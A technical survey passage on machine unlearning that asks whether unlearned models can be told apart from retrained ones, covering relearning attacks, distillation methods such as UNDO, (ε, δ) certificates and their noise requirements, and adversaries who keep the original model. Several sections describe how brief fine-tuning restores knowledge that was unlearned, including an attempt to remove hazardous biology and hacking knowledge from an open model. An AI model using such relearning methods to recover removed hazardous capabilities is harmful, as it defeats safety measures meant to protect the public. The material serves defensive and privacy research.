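Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training one model to match another's outputs. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean text. The retrained model, which they call the oracle, had the same architecture but was trained only on the English text. They then trained the original model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, using the KL divergence as the loss, which fell close to zero. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised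 network to imitate the oracle in the same way.

They fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at every checkpoint. The matched original model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The control relearned at close to the oracle's speed. A second experiment, which used 300-million-parameter models and multiplication and division as the material to forget, showed the same pattern.

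Both imitators had a small KL divergence from the oracle, but only the one that started from the original model's weights had a head start in learning Korean. The remaining gap in outputs is unlikely to explain this, since the control had one too. An adversary who downloads the matched model and knows how fast a retrained model learns Korean could recognise it from its learning curve. This test is easy because half of the original training data was Korean. It would be harder if the deleted data were a few customer records, because there would be much less to relearn.

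Other studies have found that unlearned language models quickly regain what they lost, but this alone does not distinguish them from retrained models. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of the forget set, after which it recovered much of the rest. A retrained model might also learn something about the rest from such a sample. That is a less likely explanation for the paper's other attack, in which 1,000 examples of general instructions restored the knowledge in most of the unlearned models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports recovery after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not overlap with the forgotten content. Ideally, a retrained model would recover nothing from such data.

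A good score before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) pairs checkpoints from two unlearning methods so that both have almost the same accuracy on the forget set. After the same attack, one method's checkpoints consistently regained less of what they had unlearned.

*UNO* (2025) includes a retrained control for image generators that had to stop producing one kind of picture. After 50 updates on the forgotten material, every unlearned model had recovered more than the retrained model on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A developer who wants to keep a capability out of a model would welcome the MNIST result, but an adversary can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one whether it relearns too slowly or too quickly.

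The adversary may not need the deleted data. Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs. They then froze each network except for its last layer, and trained a new last layer to identify species of flowers. Networks retrained without the 20 classes reached 90.3% accuracy. Seven of the eight methods reached between 75.5% and 85.6%, because unlearning had damaged some features that a retrained network has, or had failed to develop them. The eighth, influence unlearning, reached 89.7%, the same as the original model, whose features it had hardly changed. It stood out in a different test, in which the new last layer was trained on the retained set and half of the forget set. Most of the eight methods had done well on standard scores, but nobody had matched their outputs to a retrained model's as closely as in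 the Korean experiment, so some of the difference may already have been visible in the outputs.

Dolgova and colleagues also show that retraining can produce features that the original model never had. In their mathematical example, the original model relies on a shortcut, but deleting even a tiny share of the data makes the retrained model rely on a different feature instead. Unlearning by fine-tuning on random labels does not cause this switch. If the forget set is 1% of the data, this kind of unlearning leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature, whereas under retraining that ratio tends to zero.

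### Copying the outputs into a new network

The control in the Korean experiment suggested a remedy, since it had learned the oracle's behaviour without the original model's head start. A developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied a standard unlearning method to the original model, then trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a procedure called *distillation*. The new networks relearned much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model.

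The result depends on the quality of the unlearned model. In arithmetic, the best method produced a model that solved 80% of the additions and subtractions it was meant to keep and 1.3% of the multiplications and divisions it was meant to forget. A model from another method solved 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less in that case.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, the repair starts from

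(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is a random network. More damage makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80% of the compute. This is a match on one test of the weights, and another test might still tell the two models apart.

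The gains were less clear on Gemma 2, a public model with 2 billion parameters, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, because the text for it amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

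## What do ε and δ promise, and about which pair of models?

An (ε, δ) certificate limits how well any adversary can tell two distributions apart. In certified unlearning, these are distributions over whole models, weights included, so the same limit applies whether the adversary queries the model, reads its weights or fine-tunes it. Depending on ε and δ, the limit can be strict or so loose that it rules nothing out. It covers only the two distributions that the proof compares.

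### From ε and δ to an advantage

Suppose the adversary guesses "unlearned" whenever the model falls in some set S. Let t be his rate of true alarms, the probability of S under unlearning, and f his rate of false alarms, the probability of S under retraining. The definition gives t ≤ e^ε f + δ. It also applies to the models outside S, where it gives 1 − f ≤ e^ε(1 − t) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and solving for t − f, we get

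advantage = t − f ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Some pairs of distributions reach this limit. When ε = 1 and δ = 0, a yes-or-no answer reaches it if the answer is yes 73.1% of the time under one procedure and 26.9% under the other.

The same two inequalities limit the true-alarm rate of an adversary who must keep false alarms rare. At a false-alarm rate f, his true-alarm rate is at most the smaller of e^ε f + δ and 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ − f). The table gives the limits for a negligible δ.

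| ε | Largest advantage | Right guesses at even odds | Most true alarms at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95.3% | 20% |
| 10 | almost 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the adversary can guess correctly almost three times in four, but if he wrongly flags only 1% of retrained models as unlearned, he correctly flags at most 2.7% of unlearned ones. At ε = 10 there is practically no protection. With ε = 0, his largest possible advantage is δ, and with δ = 1 every pair of distributions satisfies the definition.

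Queries to a published model don't use up this budget, but each further model does, because it is a new observation. If a developer publishes k models for the same deletion, each with fresh noise and its own (ε, δ) certificate, the worst-case ratios multiply and the budgets add up to (kε, kδ). At ε = 0.1, the largest advantage rises from 0.05 after one model to 0.46 after ten and almost 1 after a hundred.

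ε can also add up over successive deletions. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting it grow to kε after k requests. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) cites a related result about two different forget sets that leave the same retained set. If each of the two unlearned models is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the retrained one, they are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. For ε = 1, this allows an adversary an advantage of 0.76 in telling which set the developer deleted.

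### How much noise a certificate takes

Certified methods commonly rely on Gaussian noise. Suppose that unlearning and retraining end at two weight vectors at most Δ apart, and that the developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of either one. Only the direction from one vector to the other helps the adversary, so he is in effect comparing two bell curves whose centres are at most Δ apart. His best advantage is at most 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The usual rule for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability is

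σ ≥ (Δ/ε) √( 2 ln(1.25/δ) ).

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, σ has to be about 9.7Δ. The adversary's advantage is then at most about 0.04, although the (ε, δ) guarantee alone would allow 0.24, because ε describes a rare case. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities varies with the noise. Its average is the KL divergence, Δ²/(2σ²), here 0.005 nats, and its standard deviation is Δ/σ, or 0.10. An ε of 0.5 is therefore almost five standard deviations above the average.

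The usual rule also requires more noise than necessary. Zhang and colleagues mention an exact condition from the literature on differential privacy, under which σ of about 7Δ is enough in this example. Adding up budgets also overestimates the privacy loss. After 100 releases with σ = 9.7Δ, the sum gives ε = 50, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. But averaging the 100 noisy copies reduces the noise only tenfold, so the adversary's advantage is at most about 0.39.

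With too little noise, there is no such margin. If Δ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the two centres can be 100 standard deviations apart, and an adversary who knows both centres will almost never make a mistake. The usual rule gives ε = 484 for δ = 1/100,000, but it is valid only for ε below 1. The exact condition gives about 5,400. Both values are too large to prevent the adversary from being right almost every time.

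### A certificate for neural networks

Most earlier certified methods needed a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid this assumption. Their method estimates the weights that retraining would produce, bounds the error of the estimate by some Δ, and then adds Gaussian noise according to the rule above.

The estimate is a *Newton step*. Near the original weights w*, the method approximates the loss on the retained set by a quadratic function and jumps to its minimum:

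w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(w*, D_r)

where ∇L(w*, D_r) is the gradient of the retained-set loss, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and λ is a positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. For a simple case, suppose the "model" is a single number w, and training minimises the average of ½(w − x)² over the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The minimum is the mean, 4. If we delete the 10, the gradient on the other three numbers is 4 − 2 = 2, the second derivative is 1, and with λ = 0 the step goes from 4 to 2, exactly where retraining would end. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the step misses.

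To bound the miss, Zhang and colleagues keep the length of the weight vector at or below a constant C during training, so that any two models are at most 2C apart. They then prove

Δ ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the second derivatives change and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Computing the inverse matrix exactly is slow, so they approximate it, which was 470 times faster on their smallest network and adds another term to the bound.

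This bound is useful only if it is below 2C, because the original model is already within 2C of the retrained one (both weight vectors have length at most C). That requires λ_min to be greater than MC, but in a network with a non-convex loss, λ_min is typically zero or negative. A developer who skipped the Newton step and added noise to the original weights would then have a certificate at least as good.

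### The noise in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three networks that classify small images, deleting 1,000 training images each time. They chose a σ small enough to keep the networks accurate, then worked out ε and δ. They used a σ of 0.01 for the network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.001 for the other two. They report an ε between 100 and 5,000 with a δ between 0.1 and 1. None of these values usefully limits the adversary's advantage.

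Even these values depend on guesses. The true value of M is intractable to compute for a network, so they set M and a similar constant for the gradient to 1, and λ_min to 0. Their theorem requires λ to exceed the norm of H, but for the MNIST network they used λ = 1, although they measured a norm of about 12.1. They argue that a smaller λ only makes the bound larger, but this is true only if λ + λ_min is positive, which they also assumed. They acknowledge that the calculated certification level can be imprecise.

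For the network trained on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 cut the error bound from 35,078 to 44, but the measured distance between the unlearned and retrained weights only fell from 26.5 to 26.2. A large λ shrinks the Newton step to almost nothing, so the step seems to have brought the weights no closer to the retrained ones. A footnote in the paper corrects one term of the bound by an extra factor of roughly λ, but the listed bounds appear to come from the old formula. With the correction, the bound of 44 becomes about 2,700.

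A distance of 26.2 is about 26,000 times the σ of 0.001, so the noise hides nothing from someone who knows both sets of weights. This doesn't prove that the weights reveal the deleted images, because most of the distance may be the ordinary difference between two training runs. The weight vectors in this experiment have length at most 20, and two vectors of length 18.5 at right angles are also 26.2 apart. To get ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000 with the simple bound Δ = 2C = 40, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 388 to every weight, which would destroy the network.

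The unlearned network also behaved much like the original on the deleted images. It classified 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 88.0% for the original and 82.7% for the retrained network. Zhang and colleagues point to other tests in which their method did well, such as a membership-inference attack that was right 78.0% of the time against their network and 79.8% against the retrained one. Such scores are evidence about particular attacks. People offer the same kind of evidence for heuristic methods, and the certificate adds almost nothing to it.

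### The retrained model gets the noise too

Zhang and colleagues' definition compares two models. To get the first, the developer trains on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. To get the second, the developer trains on the retained set alone and then runs the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set, which changes the weights only by adding noise. The certificate therefore compares an unlearned model with a *noisy* retrained model.

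The guarantee couldn't compare the unlearned model with plain retraining, because the proof treats training as finding the exact minimiser of the loss. If there is only one minimiser, plain retraining produces the same weight vector every time. The noise moves the unlearned model off that vector with probability one. An adversary can always tell the two models apart by checking for it, so no δ below 1 is possible.

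*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) has this problem because its definition compares the unlearned model with plain retraining, but its theorem adds noise only to the unlearned model. The 2019 certified removal method avoided this for linear models by adding the noise during training, so retraining included it too.

A noisy retrained model is a reasonable standard for the person whose data the developer deletes. It was never trained on her data, so a model that nobody can distinguish from it reveals little about her. The function S₀ in Golatkar and colleagues' definition is similar, since it may do anything except use the forget set. But a developer who simply retrains has no reason to add noise, so an adversary who can read the weights may recognise the noise and conclude that the developer did something else, even when the certificate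 is sound.

The exact minimiser is an idealisation, because engineers stop training a network early and different random seeds lead to different weights. Zhang and colleagues extend their bound to training that stops early by assuming a limit on the remaining gradient. Their worst-case argument also holds across random seeds, because any two models they allow are within 2C of each other. A smaller Δ would require showing that retraining ends near a particular point, which is much harder for networks.

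### Less noise for the same certificate

For simpler models, developers can often use much less noise. Differential privacy has to hide a record in *any* possible dataset, so its noise must cover the largest change that a record could make in the worst one. Heinzler and colleagues point out that unlearning only has to match retraining on the retained set that the developer actually has. They define the *retain sensitivity* of a computation g at a retained set R as

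max over Z of ‖g(R ∪ Z) − g(R)‖

where Z is any set of at most m extra records. Take the median of numbers between 0 and 100. In the worst dataset, one extra number can move the median by 50. But if the retained numbers are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, one extra number moves it by at most 0.5, so a hundredth of the noise gives the same certificate.

In linear and logistic regression, the penalty on large weights does a similar job to the gaps between these numbers. When the loss curves steeply, adding a record moves its minimum only a little. Standard calculations include only the curvature from the penalty, of strength λ, while Heinzler and colleagues also include the curvature λ_R from the retained data. This multiplies the noise by λ/λ_R. For least squares on Californian census data, the data contribute 0.0048, so with λ = 0.0001 the noise falls to about a fiftieth. The error bound for a Newton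 step depends on the cube of the curvature, so a factor of 50 in curvature changes that bound by a factor of 125,000. These are ratios between upper bounds on the change, so the true saving may differ.

Heinzler and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. When the penalty was weak, the older calculation required so much noise that accuracy fell almost to chance. With the new calculation, accuracy came close to that of retraining in some settings. In a related least-squares experiment, where the curvature of the data was close to zero, 1,000 gradient steps with the new calculation were still not enough.

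The scale of the smaller noise depends on the retained data, so it may reveal something about the people whose records remain. Heinzler and colleagues note that certified unlearning need not protect those records. The method also requires a loss that curves upward in every direction. The loss of a deep network generally doesn't, so the method can't reduce the noise for the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

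### Accuracy under noise

For networks, Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, start from noisy fine-tuning, which caps the length of the original weight vector and then trains on the retained set, adding Gaussian noise at every step. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% when noisy fine-tuning began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning afterwards did not restore it. The noise on each weight, with standard deviation σ, may be modest, but its total length over d weights is about σ√d. For the 4.36 million weights in their MNIST network, that is about 2,100σ.

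Dolgova and Stich also argue that certificates of this type tend to ruin accuracy. The proof for noisy fine-tuning covers *any* two starting models within the cap, including a random, untrained network. Suppose that T steps from the original model reliably produce an accurate network. Then T steps from the random network must do so almost as reliably, because the certificate guarantees that the two results are hard to tell apart. T steps are then enough to retrain from scratch, so unlearning has saved no time. They present this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because the argument relies on a small ε and on retraining times that don't change much when one accepts a slightly higher risk of failure. Zhang and colleagues' bound has the same difficulty, because it also covers any two models within the cap.

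Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into orthogonal blocks, run the noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time, and finish with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The noise per weight stays the same, but each step disturbs only part of the network. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, so each block gets a share of the total budget. They also replace the cap with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. With both changes, a network that had to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes reached 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining.

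The certificate holds only if the actual distance is no larger than the estimate. Dolgova and Stich measured the distance in ten pairs of training runs, each pair with the same starting weights, seeds and data order, and chose a cautious estimate, such as a high quantile. Ten pairs are too few to tell us much about rare cases. Even if they took the largest of the ten distances, an eleventh pair would exceed it about one time in eleven. Their experiments use δ = 1/100,000, but without the condition, δ would also have to include roughly that chance of exceeding the estimate. They state the condition openly and show how to recalculate the budget for a finished run if the estimate proves too low.

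Many experiments delete records at random, but real deletion requests may come mostly from one country or concern one sensitive topic. The retained data then differs systematically from the original data, and a single Newton step is likely to land further from the retrained model. Guo and Cao deleted such skewed sets and compared test scores with those of retrained models. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 69.2% and the retrained network scored 78.4%. On MNIST, the gap was 4.2 points.

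Guo and Cao's alternative takes several smaller Newton steps, each kept within a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. It reduced the gaps to 3.2 and 1.4 points. The comparison is not exact, because the retrained CIFAR-10 network for their method scored 76.8% instead of 78.4%, which they say may explain part of the difference.

Guo and Cao describe the older guarantees as largely ineffective for skewed deletions, but their results show a loss of accuracy, not a broken certificate. Zhang and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about which records the developer deletes, because the worst-case distance of 2C already covers every choice. Guo and Cao's bound on Δ shrinks with each step, but it assumes that the loss plus a penalty curves upward everywhere the steps go. The bound is on the distance to the minimum of that penalised loss, which may not be where ordinary retraining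 ends.

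## Why does holding the original model change the answer?

The bounds so far assume that the adversary trying to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one has never seen the original. An adversary who has the original can compare it with the model he is testing. An unlearned model was made from that original and usually still resembles it, while a retrained model started from new random weights.

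### Who has the original

If a developer published the weights, anyone who downloaded them before the deletion still has them. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) quotes a passage of the General Data Protection Regulation that requires companies that have made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about an erasure request. Such a notice may persuade honest holders to delete their copies, but an adversary can ignore it.

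Users who can only query a model can still save its answers, even though they can't copy its weights. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) both study an adversary who can query the model before and after the deletion. In the 2026 paper, the adversary sees output probabilities but doesn't know the architecture or the unlearning method.

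The person who asked for the deletion may also have used the earlier model, and knows which of their records the developer had to delete. Brimhall and colleagues base their adversary on such a user, let the adversary choose the forget set, and provide the original model, the training data and both algorithms. They acknowledge that a real adversary may have less, but a method that is safe against this adversary is also safe against weaker ones.

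Other evaluations do not give the adversary the original model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a game in which the adversary sees the output of a single model, either unlearned or retrained, and never sees any weights. This is a reasonable way to measure how close a method comes to retraining, but a method can pass the test even if someone who kept the original could easily recognise the unlearned model. The usual definition of unlearning has the same gap. According to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), an unlearning algorithm takes the original model as an input, but the criterion typically constrains only the distribution of the model it returns.

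### Comparing pairs of models

Suppose that a trained model labels the blurry photograph from earlier "cat" or "dog" with probability one half each, depending on the random seed, and that unlearning a few customer records does not change this label. Across training runs, half of the unlearned models and half of the retrained ones label it "cat", so the adversary cannot tell them apart from the label alone. But if he knows that the original model labeled it "dog", he can check for a match. The unlearned model always matches the original, while a model retrained with a new seed matches it half the time. If he guesses "unlearned" whenever they match, he is right 75% of the time. With only the original's saved labels for ten such photographs, he is right 99.95% of the time, because a retrained model matches all ten only once in 1,024 times if the labels vary independently between runs.

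A divergence bound between M_u and M_c compares their separate distributions. This adversary sees a pair, either (M_o, M_u) or (M_o, M_c), so his ability to tell them apart depends on the divergence between the two *joint* distributions. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a gain from holding M_o, because he did not compute M_o from the model he is testing. He also can't replace M_o by training his own model on the full dataset. That model would come from the same distribution as M_o, but it would be no closer to the unlearned model than to a retrained one.

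Suppose that retraining uses fresh randomness. For a fixed dataset, M_c is then independent of M_o, and the probability of a pair (o, m) under retraining is P(o)P_c(m). The ratio between the pair's probabilities under unlearning and retraining splits into two factors:

P(o, m) / ( P(o)P_c(m) ) = [ P(o, m) / ( P(o)P_u(m) ) ] × [ P_u(m) / P_c(m) ]

If we take logarithms and average over the pairs that unlearning produces, we get

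KL( (M_o, M_u) ‖ (M_o, M_c) ) = I(M_o; M_u) + KL(M_u ‖ M_c).

The new term, I(M_o; M_u), is the *mutual information* between the original and the unlearned model, which is the KL divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is never negative, and it is zero when knowing one model doesn't help predict the other. For one photograph, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the whole divergence because the second term is zero. A bound on KL(M_u‖M_c) limits only the second term.

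An adversary who knows the data expects any model trained on the retained set to resemble the original, so this resemblance doesn't help him tell a retrained model from an unlearned one. But an unlearned model also carries the effects of random choices in the original training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If training involves no randomness, the data determine the original model, and the mutual information is zero.

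Garg and colleagues also compare joint distributions. They require that, after a company deletes a user's data, its memory and everything it has sent to others have almost the same joint distribution as if she had never supplied the data. If the company has published its original model, this requirement is stricter than the comparison above, and even full retraining can fail it because the published model already depends on her data.

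### An example with one weight, and with many

Suppose the model is a single number. Training draws M_o from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Unlearning adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, so M_u = M_o + noise. Retraining draws M_c independently from the same distribution as M_o.

Taken alone, M_u has a variance of 1.01 and M_c has a variance of 1. The divergence between them is

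KL(M_u ‖ M_c) = ½(1.01 − 1 − ln 1.01) ≈ 0.000025 nats,

and by Pinsker's inequality, an adversary without the original is right at most 50.2% of the time. The mutual information is about 93,000 times as large:

I(M_o; M_u) = ½ ln(1 + 1/0.1²) ≈ 2.31 nats.

An adversary who has the original model can guess "unlearned" whenever the number he is shown is within 0.25 of M_o. The unlearned model differs from the original only by the noise, and 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, so this rule correctly identifies 98.8% of unlearned models. The difference between a retrained model and the original has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so a retrained model is within 0.25 of M_o only 14% of the time. If the two kinds of model are equally likely, the adversary is right about 92% of the time.

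Making the separate distributions identical hardly changes this. If the developer multiplies M_o by √0.99, or about 0.995, before adding the noise, M_u has variance exactly 1. Then KL(M_u‖M_c) is zero and M_u satisfies an (ε, δ) certificate with ε = δ = 0, but the mutual information is still 2.30 nats.

The gap in accuracy between the two adversaries grows quickly with the number of weights. Suppose a model has ten independent weights, each behaving like the one above without the rescaling. An adversary without the original is right at most 50.6% of the time. An adversary with the original can add up the ten squared differences, which total about 0.1 on average for an unlearned model and 20 for a retrained one. If he guesses "unlearned" whenever the sum is below 0.5, he is wrong less than once in a million guesses.

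In a large network, a much fainter resemblance to the original can be enough to tell the models apart, even if noise hides it in each individual weight. Suppose that unlearning scrambles each weight until its correlation with the original weight is only 0.01. An adversary who looks at one weight can guess whether the model was unlearned or retrained with at best about 50.2% accuracy. But if the network has ten million such independent weights, the adversary can multiply each weight by its counterpart in the original and add up the products. The sum averages zero for a retrained model, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, and 100,000 for an unlearned one.

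The weights of real networks are neither independent nor normally distributed, but *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that resemblances of this kind survive in practice. The paper tests whether two models started from independent random weights by comparing the similarity of their weights and internal activations with that of simulated copies. On all 210 pairs of 21 publicly available language models, the tests correctly identified every pair that was not independent. The tests are valid whatever data the models were trained on, which matters here because the original and the retrained model share most of their data. However, the paper did not test unlearning, and an unlearning method that changes the weights heavily might be harder to trace.

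The resemblance can also show in a model's answers. Brimhall and colleagues used their KLDScore to compare unlearned and retrained models with the original on noisy copies of the forget set. The unlearned models generally diverged much less from the original than the retrained models did.

### If retraining reuses the random seed

A developer might retrain with the same seed as before, so that the new run begins from the same starting weights. The retrained model is then no longer independent of the original, and the identity above does not hold. The divergence between the pairs is now the average, over originals, of

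KL( M_u given M_o ‖ M_c given M_o ).

Suppose that in the one-weight example, retraining with the old seed also gives M_o plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. Then, for any given original, the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, so holding the original does not help the adversary tell them apart. With a real network, how much reusing the seed helps the developer depends on how close the retrained model ends up to the original.

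Reusing the seed can also make the adversary's task easier. If he knows the seed, the data and the training procedure, and nothing else in training is random, he can retrain the model himself and get exactly M_c. He can then detect any unlearned model that differs from M_c in even a single weight.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines deletion for data systems in general and allows either kind of comparison. The joint distribution of everything the adversary has seen and the system's final state must stay nearly the same when we replace that state with the final state of a system that ran an equivalent sequence of operations, for instance one in which the deleted record never appeared. The second system may use the same randomness as the first or fresh randomness.

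Their example is a hash table, which stores each record at a position computed by a randomly chosen function. In one design, deleting a record leaves exactly the table that would have existed without it, as long as the function stays the same. This design passes perfectly when compared with a table built using the same randomness, but it generally fails when compared with one built using fresh randomness. The new table would use a different function and put the records in different places, and the adversary may have learned something about the old function from earlier answers. Either comparison is reassuring for the person whose record was deleted, because both reference tables were built without her record.

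### Running the deletion again

If the unlearning step involves no randomness, the adversary can apply it to his copy of the original and check whether the result matches the model he is testing. An unlearned model will match exactly, apart from any rounding differences between computers, while a model retrained with a fresh seed almost certainly won't. Brimhall and colleagues formalize this argument as a theorem about deterministic unlearning methods.

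To repeat the unlearning step, the adversary needs the original model's weights, since saved answers are not enough. He also needs the forget set, the unlearning method's settings and any retained data the method uses. A user who asked the developer to delete her own records may not know what else was deleted at the same time, and then she can't repeat the step exactly. An adversary who has the data but doesn't know which records were deleted can try different candidates, as in the exhaustive search that Dine and Furon concede is possible.

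Randomness in the original training does not protect the developer. Consider again the model with a single number w, trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. This time the developer draws a random number b before training and adds bw to the loss, which moves the minimum from 4 to 4 − b. After the 10 is deleted, a Newton step takes the model to 2 − b, while retraining with a fresh random number b′ gives 2 − b′. Since b and b′ come from the same distribution, so do the unlearned and retrained models, and the certificate is perfect. But suppose b was 0.7, so the original model is 3.3. An adversary who has the original knows that the Newton step subtracts 2, so the unlearned model must be 1.3. If b′ can take any value in a continuous range, the retrained model is practically never 1.3, so the adversary can almost always tell which model he has been given.

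Before the adversary sees the original model, b could be anything, and this uncertainty makes the two distributions overlap. He can work out b from the original, and unlearning adds no uncertainty. If retraining reused b, it would also end at 1.3, and he could not tell the models apart, as with the hash table.

In their 2019 certified removal method for linear models, Guo and colleagues draw a random vector b once, when they train the original model, and add the product of b and the weights to the loss. Their removal step is a Newton step that adds no noise and whose formula does not contain b, so someone with the original weights, the data and the deleted record can repeat it. They can also calculate b. The gradient of the perturbed loss is zero at its minimum, so b equals minus the gradient of the ordinary loss at the original weights. The certificate is still correct for the comparison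 it makes, because its definition does not give the adversary the original model.

*SISA*, an exact unlearning method for any kind of model, has a similar weakness. It divides the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) proves that a version of this scheme matches full retraining perfectly if the deletion requests don't depend on the published models. But if the deleted record was in one of ten shards, nine of the ten models don't change, and an adversary who has the original weights will recognise them. Full retraining with a new random division and new seeds would have changed all ten.

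Gupta and colleagues studied a related problem in which users choose what to delete after seeing the original model. In one of their examples, the training set contains every record twice and the developer divides it at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table containing only the records in that shard, and the three models vote. The vote gives the right label only if the two copies of a record are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. An adversary who sees the predictions asks the developer to delete every record that the ensemble labels correctly. The unlearned ensemble then gets every remaining record wrong, while full retraining would divide them again and get about two thirds of them right. The adversary could infer the random division from the original's predictions and use it to choose a forget set that would expose the method. *Modeling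 Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also lists this dependence on earlier models as a limitation of the usual definitions.

Noise that the developer draws at the time of the deletion is different, because the original model contains no information about it. Zhang and colleagues' method for neural networks adds such noise after its Newton step. Brimhall and colleagues classify this method as not randomised, but with the noise its theorem requires, repeating the step on the original model gives only a near match.

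At the noise levels in the experiments, the adversary probably needs only a near match. On CIFAR-10, the total length of the noise would equal the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights (about 26) only if the network had nearly 700 million weights, far more than an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has. The method approximates the Newton step from random samples of the retained data, which adds some error to the adversary's prediction, but with the largest λ this error is as tiny as the step itself.

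A certificate can hold even against someone who has the original model, if enough fresh noise is added. The worst-case bound of Zhang and colleagues covers any two models within their cap on the weights, so it applies to each particular original. The standard of comparison is again a noisy retrained model. But for a small ε, the bound requires far too much noise to be usable.

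## How often has such an adversary succeeded, and what does success show?

In experiments on small image classifiers, adversaries who had the original model distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one between 60% and 100% of the time. Brimhall and colleagues built these adversaries to test four unlearning methods, one of them certified. Their results show that the models differed, but an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without containing any information about the deleted data.

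### The experiments on image classifiers

Their adversary has the original model and both algorithms, and he chooses the training data as well as the forget set. The challenger then gives him an unlearned model and a retrained one in random order, either with all their weights or through an interface that only answers queries. He wins if he correctly says which is which.

The experiments used only part of the adversary's power. The forget sets were random instead of carefully chosen, and both of the adversary's tests used only the models' outputs, not their weights.

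The first test measures how far each candidate has moved from the original model M_o. For a candidate M, it computes

KLDScore(M) = Σ over forget-set images x of KL( M(x + noise) ‖ M_o(x + noise) )

where M(x) stands for the probabilities that M gives to the possible labels, and the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.1. For example, suppose that on some image the original gives the right label a probability of 0.98, the unlearned model 0.97 and the retrained model 0.80. If we lump the other labels together, the unlearned model's divergence from the original is about 0.002 nats and the retrained model's is about 0.30. Over 100 such images the totals are 0.2 and 30, and the adversary guesses that the model with the lower total is the unlearned one.

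The second test, MIAScore, runs a membership-inference attack on the forget set. Developers of unlearning methods often try to make this score as low as possible, so that the attack rarely identifies a deleted image as training data. But a retrained model doesn't have the lowest possible score, because the attack classifies some images the model never saw as training data. A method that pushes the score below that of a retrained model therefore makes the unlearned model easier to tell from a retrained one. All three heuristic methods in the experiments (bad teacher, amnesiac unlearning and selective synaptic dampening) did this, although dampening stopped doing so when the forget set had more than 30 images.

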